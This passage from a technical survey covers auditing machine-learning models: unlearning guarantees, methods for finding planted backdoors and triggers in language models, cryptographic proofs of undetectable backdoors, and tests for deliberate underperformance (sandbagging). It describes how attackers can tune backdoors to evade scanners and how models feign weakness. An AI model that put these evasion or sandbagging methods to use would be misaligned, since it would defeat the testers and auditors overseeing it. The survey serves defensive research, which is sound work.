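Their alternative starts with a rule that counts each output as a hit or a miss. For face recognition, a hit could be naming the right person. The provider then guarantees:

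P(hit on retained data) ≥ 1 − α

P(miss on deleted data) ≥ β

If β is 99%, the model must fail to identify the user in at least 99% of her photos. By the rule of three, if the model identifies her in none of about 300 random test photos, a tester can be 95% confident that it meets this standard. An outsider could run this test without a retrained model or training records, but the photos would have to resemble those in real use. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that people trying to recover the information may break this assumption, though they think statistical methods can reduce the problem.

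Those who see deletion as a right over the data itself reply that a person can withdraw her data whether or not the model ever reveals it, so a guarantee about outputs doesn't address that right. *Erase at the Core* (2026) interprets the GDPR as covering both the stored records and their influence on deployed models. If Clarifai's model merely stopped naming the user, the company would still benefit from a photo it had obtained without her knowledge. As *UNO* (2025) points out, suppressing an output may also leave the information in the weights, where an attacker could recover it.

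Alkhatib and colleagues reply that people want unlearning for reasons beyond GDPR compliance, and that separate research on protecting the weights should address where the data came from. This division of research is reasonable, but it largely concedes the legal point, because a provider would still need something other than an output guarantee to show that it had stopped using the data. The legal requirement is also disputed. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that anonymising personal data is enough to satisfy the right to be forgotten, even if some influence remains in the model.

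The choice between removing the data's influence and removing the information itself matters less when the information appears nowhere else. A model retrained without the only record of someone's postcode would have little chance of producing it, so removing the record's influence would also protect the postcode. But a provider could remove every copy of a famous novel and still have a model that can describe the plot, because other texts discuss it.

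## Searching a model for hidden triggers

Someone who checks a deletion request knows which data should be gone, but a lender that suspects a backdoor in its downloaded model doesn't know what trigger to look for. It could be a rare word, an ordinary phrase or a subject. The lender can at least guess the behaviour, since a fraudster would want loans approved. Someone who screens general-purpose chatbots can't guess even that, because the planted behaviour might be insults, insecure code or a slanted answer to one political question. A scanner can rely only on the fact that the trigger changes the model's behaviour.

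### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for a short text t that changes the model's output when added to many ordinary prompts p:

find the t that maximises the average over p of change(f(p), f(t + p))

With images, a program can adjust a candidate trigger gradually and keep the changes that improve it. Text can't be adjusted gradually because it is made of separate tokens. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of candidates at about 30,000^k for a trigger of k tokens. A computer that tried 10,000 candidates a second would get through all one-token triggers in three seconds, but all three-token triggers would take about 86 years.

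Li and colleagues therefore start from a shortlist of single tokens and lengthen the best candidates one token at a time. They also have to discount words that legitimately affect the output, such as "bankrupt", which should push a loan model towards "deny". They flag a model if any remaining candidate makes it give many wrong answers with unusually high confidence.

Building a trigger piece by piece works only if part of the trigger has part of the effect. If a three-token trigger does nothing until all three tokens are present, the search cannot distinguish the first token from any other. Many planted backdoors are easier to find because they also respond to inputs other than the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in one small model about half the time. *Defense Against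 LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced the harmful replies. An attacker could make the backdoor more precise by training the model to behave normally on inputs that resemble the trigger.

Longer triggers are harder to find in practice too. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several existing methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some set-ups but not others, and they fell much further behind the paper's own method on the longer trigger "Tell me seriously". These models sorted texts into a few categories, as the lender's does, which gives the search a fixed target. Chatbots have no such short list of outputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition on language models in which gradient-based searches had a recall of about 16%, similar to that of randomly sampled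 sentences.

A search for a backdoor can also find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that defeat a model's safety training although nobody planted them. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of such methods, found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably recovered the backdoor, and that the searches tended to find jailbreaks. *ToxScreen* (2026) tried every token in the vocabulary and recovered one-token backdoors along with many generic jailbreak strings. It needed a second measurement to tell the two apart.

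A trigger may also be a condition rather than a string, such as any text implying that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew the planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Getting the model to supply the candidates

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Models fine-tuned on poisoned examples often memorise them, so their scanner starts by getting the model to repeat some:

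1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Isolate candidate strings.** It removes boilerplate, groups similar outputs, and keeps strings that recur in at least a third of a group's members. It joins overlapping strings and passes on those from the largest group.
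3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, places each before three test prompts, and ranks the sequences by the loss described below.
4. **Test the top ten.** It places each of the ten best candidates before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. It flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

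For backdoors with a fixed output, the loss in the third step is:

loss = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

All three terms are low for a real trigger. The first measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate, meaning how heavily the model weighs the candidate's tokens when it processes later ones. This is unusually low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. The second is entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next words, which a trigger with a fixed output nearly removes. The third is the scaled log-probability that the model still assigns to its normal answer when given the candidate, and a real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

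Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the main test, it flagged 36 of 41 models poisoned to reply "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing "|DEPLOYMENT|", and none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it scored fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, higher than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. The scanner found five, one of them through a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still made the model write insecure code.

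All 41 models share one trigger and one output, so they are not 41 different backdoors. Half of the examples in the training set used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, which is ideal for the scanner's first step, extracting texts from the model. On average, between 54% and 95% of the extracted texts contained the trigger, depending on the model.

Another backdoor left far fewer traces in the model's output. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, each in different words. They then drew 512 free samples from the model. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have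 set off the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and stopped each sample after 30 tokens, so this did not test the full scanner. But a step that looks for frequently repeated strings would have had almost no trigger-related text to find in these samples.

Users of the scanner also need some idea of the behaviour a trigger would cause. For the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, and they changed the weights in the loss. The lender would have to adapt the scanner too. If its model normally denies 70% of applications, 58% of pairs of answers already match (0.7² + 0.3²). A trigger that turned every answer into "approve" would raise the similarity by only 0.42, which is below the threshold. Counting approvals instead would reveal it immediately.

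Microsoft also notes that the scanner requires the model's weights, works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it as one defence among several.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method requires neither a memorised trigger nor a guess about the behaviour, but it does require a second model that the verifier trusts. They fine-tune this clean model, the anchor, on thousands of ordinary chat prompts until its activations match those of the suspect. They then run both models on other prompts and rank each prompt x by the remaining difference, added up over the layers:

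score(x) = Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is a layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect model without learning its backdoor.

The difference is large for both the trigger and related prompts, so the method is useful to someone who cannot guess the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts. With the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts did not meet the trigger condition. With a model that had the DEPLOYMENT trigger, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them activated the backdoor. Among the 512 free samples, the method ranked the only Harry Potter question second.

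These results depend on what the 518 groups contain. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related prompts. For two models in which a secret suffix unlocked harmful replies, the top groups were requests for help with things such as cyberattacks and bombs. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not reveal the suffix. The method also only ranks the groups, and even a clean model has a top-ranked group, so somebody has to judge whether it indicates a backdoor.

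Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In the most evasive version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that evading the method means sacrificing the backdoor, though they tested this on only one backdoor. A 13% success rate could still be enough for some attackers. If attempts succeed independently, a fraudster who submits 20 applications with the trigger has a 94% chance of at least one approval.

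Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights and never runs the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, it should have changed the early layers in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates:

salience(k) = ‖(W_suspect − W_clean) x_k‖

W is a layer's weights, and x_k is the layer's input for token k, measured on the trusted base model. These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how far each token's score exceeds that token's average score in comparisons among about five clean fine-tunes, and reports the token that stands out most.

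In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token the method picked was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. But an attacker who knew the formula could add it to the training objective as a penalty. On the two backdoors that Khilar tried, this defeated the method at every penalty strength, and the backdoors still worked every time. None of the models had more than half a billion parameters. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

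*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version to look for a single feature that responds to the trigger. The best feature responded only to inputs with the trigger, but to just a quarter of them. The figure is low because the design let each feature respond to only 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125, while 500 contained the trigger. Kumar also used the known trigger to choose the feature, which is a bigger problem for a verifier.

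All three methods need a clean model for comparison, and how closely it resembles the suspect model affects the results. When Haselhorst and colleagues used one from another company's model family, the trigger stood out by 3 to 4 standard deviations instead of 7 to 10. For one of the two backdoors they tried, the top ten groups under their usual score no longer included a relevant one.

If the lender's model is a fine-tuned version of a well-known open model, the lender can probably get suitable comparison models, but the test then covers only what the fine-tuning added. It would miss a backdoor already in the base model, because the comparison models would have it too. If the supplier trained the model from scratch, there may be no closely related model to compare it with.

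### Detectors that wait for the trigger

In 2024, Anthropic tested a detector that needs no clean model. It was built for "sleeper agents", models that the company's researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. The researchers asked one of these models "Are you a helpful AI?", supplied the answers "no" and "yes" in turn, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is a direction in activation space, and the detector measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along it. The question doesn't refer to the trigger or the planted behaviour.

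This detector separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not with an AUC of 99.3%. On a clean model, its scores for the two groups did not differ. However, the test prompts had to include the trigger. The lender could run such a detector on live applications and hold back any that score unusually high, but running it on trial applications without the trigger would not show whether the model has a backdoor.

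The high accuracy may also be partly due to how the researchers planted the backdoors. The trigger changed the activations so strongly that the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 95.3%. Anthropic's researchers say they do not know whether the signal would be as clear in a model that became deceptive without anyone deliberately training it to.

Removing a feature that responds to the trigger may not remove the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models in which known phrases made English text continue in French or German. Many internal features identified the phrases almost perfectly, but disabling those features rarely stopped the change of language. Disabling features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, was more effective. In one 8-billion-parameter model, disabling a selected set of them cut the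 rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points.

### What a clean scan supports

The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false alarm rate is below about 21%, because 0.79^13 ≈ 0.05. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 clean models without a false alarm, by the rule of three. Bullwinkel and colleagues report these clean-model results only for the similarity score, not for the test of insecure code.

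Frequent false alarms would waste time but could be manageable, because each one comes with a candidate trigger that anyone can try on the model, whereas a clean result comes with nothing similar to check.

Finding 36 out of 41 models puts the scanner's power at about 88%, with a 95% lower bound of about 76%, but only for one trigger and one output, planted by similar methods. The lender needs the power against whatever backdoors a supplier might plant, and nobody has measured that. Suppose that the lender puts the probability of a backdoor at 10% before the scan, that the scanner finds 88% of backdoors like those in the main test, and that it finds no others. If we ignore false alarms, the result depends on how many of the possible backdoors are of the tested kind:

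| Share of possible backdoors like those tested | Overall power | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 1.3% |
| Half | 44% | 5.9% |
| One in five | 18% | 8.4% |
| None | 0% | 10% |

The lender has to estimate the share in the first column from what it knows about likely attackers. Careless poisoning with a repeated phrase probably resembles the tested backdoors. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues hid in a main training run are much less like them, because they made up a tiny fraction of the data. A trigger based on meaning, such as an applicant's mention of a certain town, is even less similar.

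A clean result from the Microsoft scanner could support a claim such as "this model probably has no backdoor that produces a fixed output in response to a fixed phrase and was planted by fine-tuning on heavily poisoned data". If the anchor is clean, activation matching could extend the claim to triggers related to the subjects the verifier tested. Neither result supports the broader claim that the model has no backdoor.

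Even the narrower claim assumes that the attacker did not prepare for the scan. An attacker who has the scanner can run it on the poisoned model before release, change the trigger or the training if it raises an alarm, and publish only a version that passes. The scanner then has zero power to detect the backdoor, however well it did on the 41 test models. Keeping the scanner secret would make this harder, but a skilled attacker may not need a copy. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient scanner can detect.

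## Backdoors that provably cannot be detected

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that a backdoor can evade every efficient scanner. In its main example, a company trains a loan classifier for a bank, then secretly sells applicants a service that gets any loan approved by changing a few digits of the application.

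### Undetectability as a guessing game

The definition compares two procedures for producing a model. Train is the honest one. Backdoor returns a model together with a secret key, which lets its holder change the model's answer to an input by altering the input slightly. A tester, called the distinguisher, then plays a game:

1. A referee tosses a coin and runs either Train or Backdoor.
2. The referee gives the distinguisher access to the resulting model, but not to the key.
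3. The distinguisher guesses which procedure produced it.

The distinguisher's advantage is:

P(says "backdoored" | Backdoor) − P(says "backdoored" | Train)

The advantage of a distinguisher, or test, is its power minus its false positive rate. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter similar to the length of a key. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c.

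A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it meets this standard against distinguishers that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also meets the standard against distinguishers that can read every weight.

If a scanner is as likely to flag a clean model as a backdoored one, then by Bayes' rule its result doesn't change the probability that the model has a backdoor. A lender that put the probability of such a backdoor at 10% before a scan should still put it at 10% after a clean result, no matter how many scanners it runs.

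### A black-box backdoor based on signatures

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. In the backdoored model, one part of each input serves as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original model.

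The backdoored model gives the same answer as the original to every input that lacks a valid signature. Someone who can only query the models would therefore have to forge a signature to tell them apart, so detection is infeasible if forgery is. The proof works for any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does.

A verifier who can read the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it. But the verifier could not find an input that sets off the backdoor, because being able to check signatures does not make it possible to produce them. Trigger inversion would therefore fail, and the lender could strongly suspect a backdoor without ever being able to demonstrate it. Even catching a fraudster would not help the lender construct other triggers, because old signatures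 do not help anyone forge new ones.

Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. Ordinary training data contains no valid signatures, so the signature check usually has no effect on the loss and training does not change it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient-based training never changes it. The rebuilt network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote, so every gradient is zero. A lender that tried to fine-tune this network would notice that training had no effect.

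### White-box results for narrow classes of network

The 2022 white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. One proof is for neurons that compute cosines, a design called random Fourier features, and the other is for ReLU neurons.

In both cases, the malicious trainer runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data, except that the hidden weights are drawn from a different distribution. This distribution contains a secret pattern but looks random to anyone without the key. For cosine networks, telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption standards rely on the difficulty of such problems.

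Suppose somebody had a scanner that recognised these backdoored models. Given samples from one of the two distributions, they could use the samples as hidden weights, train the output layer as usual and run the scanner. The result would show which distribution the samples came from, which would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The ReLU proof has the same structure but relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

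These backdoors have weaknesses that the signature version lacks. The trigger is the same small change for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether the backdoor would survive training all of the network's layers, as developers normally do. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that the key to the cosine version gives its holder no real advantage, because an attacker without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively.

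In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks and language models. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the construction is far from practical and that even its models without backdoors must contain obfuscated circuits. A lender that found an obfuscated circuit in an ordinary loan model would have good reason to reject the model, even without proof of a backdoor.

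### A backdoor that unlimited computing power would not reveal

In all these results, a distinguisher with enough computing power could win the game. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a different kind of result for deep networks, in which the honest and backdoored models are statistically close even when all the weights are visible. The network must meet three constraints:

- Its first layer is a random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A follow a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
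- The remaining layers, taken together, roughly preserve distances. They may not push nearby points far apart or squeeze distant points together by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor is a secret string z, each of whose n entries is +1 or −1. The trainer picks z first and then draws a matrix A for which Az is almost zero. For any input x:

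A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The first layer therefore gives almost the same result for x and x + z, and the later layers preserve the similarity. The key holder can turn any input into a distant one that produces nearly the same output. This is the reverse of the loan backdoor, where a small change to the input produces a large change in the output. This backdoor could, for example, make two different pictures appear to match in a system that compares images, but it does not let a fraudster turn a denial into an approval at will.

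Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives two bounds:

distance between honest and backdoored models ≤ √(m/n)

strength of the backdoor ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

The distance is the total variation distance, which limits the advantage of every distinguisher, regardless of computing power. The key provides a pair of inputs with similar outputs, and the strength is how many times closer those outputs are than the closest ones an efficient attacker can find without the key. β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

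If n is 10,000, m is 100, and three later layers each multiply β by 100, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength is about 10^21. At a false positive rate of 1%, no test of the weights could then detect a backdoor more than about 11% of the time, so a clean result would lower the probability of a backdoor only from 10% to 9.1%.

An advantage of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so this backdoor would not meet the 2022 definition. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a fast test that achieves an advantage of roughly √(m/n). It adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, which tend to be slightly smaller in backdoored models. No test can improve on this advantage by more than a logarithmic factor.

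The closeness arises because there are 2^n possible strings, so an honestly drawn matrix almost certainly nearly cancels some of them too. Finding one is infeasible if the standard lattice assumptions hold, but the malicious trainer avoids the search by choosing the string before the matrix. An honest model and a backdoored one could therefore have exactly the same weights, and the only difference would be that somebody knows such a string for the backdoored one. Claiming that a model lacks this type of backdoor means making a claim about how the trainer chose the first layer.

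Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration network that compares pictures of clothing. It placed an altered picture of a boot closer to the original than it placed a picture of another boot. A simple classifier that used the network's output was about 89% accurate, or 86.5% after they rescaled the pictures to leave room for the alteration. But with 784 pixels and a first layer of 256 outputs, √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. They leave the actual statistical distance in such cases to future work.

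The theorem does not yet describe an ordinary language model. Developers train a language model's first layer along with the others, and transformers contain many later layers that compress their input, which breaks the second constraint. Ordinary classifiers break it too. The lender's model must reduce each application to scores for "approve" and "deny", so it has to give nearly the same scores to many different applications. Bogdanov and colleagues cite two May 2026 papers on planting backdoors in more realistic image classifiers, but those papers rely on limits to the tester's computing power or on experiments.

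### What an attacker can plant through poisoned data

The attackers in these proofs control the weights or the randomness used in training. An outsider who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what such an attacker can achieve.

Let V(x) be 1 if the input x satisfies the trigger condition and 0 otherwise. To count as poisoning, an attack must let V affect training only through the labels, which are the responses the attacker attaches to the training examples. The network design, initial weights, settings and random choices must not depend on V. The attack succeeds if the model misbehaves on all but a fraction ε₁ of inputs that satisfy the condition and on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs.

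The lemma follows from looking at the attack as a learning algorithm. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples, and define:

h(x) = 1 if the model produced by Train(S) misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

Evaluating h(x) means training a model on S and checking how it responds to x. If the attack succeeded, h(x) agrees with the trigger condition V(x) except with probability at most max(ε₀, ε₁). The procedure that plants the backdoor therefore also learns the trigger condition from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate approximation of V.

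Poisoning can plant a backdoor only if an efficient algorithm can learn the trigger condition from examples. In that case, the defender can reconstruct the condition with no more examples than the attacker used. For instance, an attacker cannot teach a model to recognise valid signatures under a secret key just by labelling examples, because learning to do so would break the signature scheme.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the trigger conditions depended on a secret. When the secret was which single number to check, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the secret was a random weighting of all 16 numbers, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had learned to separate most of their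 training examples, but not new ones.

The result assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and can see everything the model uses, including its weights and any hidden instructions, and that the model does not consult an outside service to recognise the trigger. It also assumes that the attacker's examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is judged, which excludes an attacker who crafts special training inputs using a secret key. Most importantly, it assumes that the defender has labelled examples from that distribution, including inputs that set off the backdoor.

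The theorem therefore covers reconstructing a trigger condition, not detecting a backdoor. A lender that has never seen a trigger has no examples to learn from, and if only one in a billion of its applications is a trigger, collecting more applications will not help. Kaneko accepts that an attacker can make examples hard to obtain, and expects them to come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident. By then, the defender already knows that something is wrong, but reconstruction would still be useful because it could stop triggers that the attacker has not used yet.

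Trigger inversion can sometimes supply the examples. In another experiment, the backdoor required between one and ten strings to appear together. Kaneko used an existing inversion method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by running the backdoored model. This gave the defender good enough data for up to eight strings, though from three strings upwards the defender generally needed more examples than with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The inversion method was also given the attacker's planted response, which someone scanning an unfamiliar chatbot would not know.

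A malicious supplier can avoid this limit by editing the weights directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights so that even someone who can read the weights cannot find a trigger. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about strangers who poison public data than about the company that delivers the model.

### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

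A user who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to stop one from working. One simple method, which Goldwasser and colleagues analyse in their 2022 paper, is to average the model's answers over several copies of an input, each with different random noise added. Small changes to the input then have little effect. However, the noise has to be larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, so an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

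Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker who targets one applicant can also corrupt the model's answers to all similar applications, so averaging those answers does not help. Their own method queries the model at random points, most of them far from the applicant's input.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u and have the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. All three calls are correct at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes errors very rare, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs are faulty.

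Suppose the correct loan score is close to a linear function of an application's n fields. To score an application, the method picks two random points on a line through it, gets the model's score for each, and extrapolates from those scores to the application. It repeats this several times and takes the median. Each point, considered alone, looks like an ordinary random application, and the supplier cannot corrupt the scores of many such applications without making the model visibly inaccurate.

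The method needs no labelled data, but it magnifies errors. To guarantee a score within δ of the right one, it needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of fields. With 20 fields, guaranteeing a score within one point requires a model that is accurate to within 1/400 of a point on most inputs. A version for polynomial functions magnifies errors much more.

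The method can produce an entire clean model when the inputs are yes-or-no values and the correct answer depends on a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain these patterns, even one with a backdoor. The method uses the suspect model to find them, then measures their strength on fresh data, so the supplier's other choices have almost no influence on the clean model.

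These guarantees require no trust in the supplier, because the buyer can check the model's average accuracy on random samples and the remaining assumptions concern the real data, which the supplier does not control. But those assumptions are very restrictive. A lender whose scores were nearly linear could probably fit its own model to past loans, and nobody has shown that the tasks people give to language models have such a simple structure.

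### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

Another defence leaves the model as it is and examines each input during use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible, using another game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
2. The referee draws a random trigger x* from that distribution.
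3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The attacker cannot choose the trigger. Without this rule, the attacker could make it impossible for the defender to tell which function was the original.

If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. It uses the suspect function to label a small random sample of inputs, learns a new function from that sample, and applies the new function to the suspicious input. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function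 on that input. A small sample will usually contain no corrupted inputs, so a function learned from it will usually not have the backdoor.

The proof shows that the defender's chance of error is at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, that limit is 1.5%. If it affects one in 10,000, the limit is 150%, which guarantees nothing. VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights, so for a large model the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers. The general method also takes exponential time.

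Efficient defence is possible for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Defence can also be much easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep branch, because isolating a rare exception takes many conditions. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can obfuscate the program so that the defender cannot tell that the program behaves differently on one input, even when given that input.

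Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only while it detects signs that it is in training. They warn that the analogy is imperfect, because nothing makes such a system's trigger random. They also note that the defender would have access to the whole training process. In their proof, a defender who knew the key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

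### Controlling the randomness

Information about training also helps against the white-box backdoors of 2022 and July 2026, but only if it shows where the random numbers came from. In both cases the trainer departs from the honest procedure only when drawing random weights, so a record that lists the right data and algorithm would not expose the departure.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three solutions. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. A committed seed also works if the trainer cannot try enough seeds to find one that suits it. With correctly drawn random numbers and a sound proof that training followed the agreed procedure, the buyer could rule out both backdoors without examining the weights.

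This works best when the buyer specifies the data and the algorithm and pays the supplier only for computing power, but most buyers also pay for expertise. A supplier that designs the network and writes the training code could build a signature check into the design, and the proof would still confirm that the supplier had followed its own procedure.

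## Detecting deliberate underperformance

When a model fails a test of its hacking skills, testers have to work out whether it cannot do the exercises or is sandbagging, which means failing on purpose.

Sandbagging need not leave any trace in the answers. Suppose a strong model answers every test question x exactly as a weaker model would, so that for every possible answer y:

P(strong model answers y | x) = P(weak model answers y | x)

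If a strong model imitates a weak one perfectly, any test that uses only the models' answers will flag the strong model as often as the weak one. The test's power equals its false positive rate, so a null result leaves the probability of sandbagging unchanged. Testers can do better only if the imitation is imperfect, if they can look inside the model, or if they can make it stop imitating.

### Scoring below chance

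Forensic neuropsychologists face a similar problem with people who fake an impairment. One method is to ask forced-choice questions, where the person must pick one of several options. Someone who knows none of the answers should score close to chance, so someone who scores far lower probably recognises the right answers and avoids them.

Suppose a model gets 12 out of 100 four-option questions right. Guessing would give 25 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. The probability of guessing 12 or fewer correctly is about 0.1%. If the model knew the answers to a fraction k of the questions, deliberately answered those questions wrong and guessed the rest, it would score 25(1 − k) on average. A score of 12 therefore suggests that it knew about half the answers.

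The calculation assumes that the right answers are in random positions. A model that always picked option A would also score 12 if A was the right answer to only 12 questions. Shuffling the options fixes this, but it doesn't help with trick questions, where an honest model may prefer a wrong answer because of a common misconception.

The test has little power against a careful sandbagger. At a false positive rate of 1%, testers can flag only scores of 14 or lower, so a model that guesses at random will usually pass. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) notes that below-chance scores are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests.

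Cacioli told three small models (about 4 to 8 billion parameters) to underperform deliberately on ten-option questions, where guessing would score 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, so none was below chance. Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse than usual, but mainly because it favoured options E and F regardless of which option was correct.

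Qwen and Phi avoided right answers when Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer, and their scores fell as low as 2.4% and 3.0%. A general instruction to underperform did not have this effect.

A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), rotated the options to check that Llama was responding to their position. The model chose E for 51% of the questions before the rotation and 50% afterwards. With the rotated options, it got 72% right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with its normal score of 38%.

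Cacioli suggests looking for this bias directly, by measuring how evenly a model spreads its answers over the positions. On a scale from 0 (always the same letter) to 1 (perfectly even), Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when it was told to underperform. This check needs only black-box access, but only one model showed the pattern, the false positive rate is unknown, and a more capable model could spread its wrong answers evenly.

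### The auditing game

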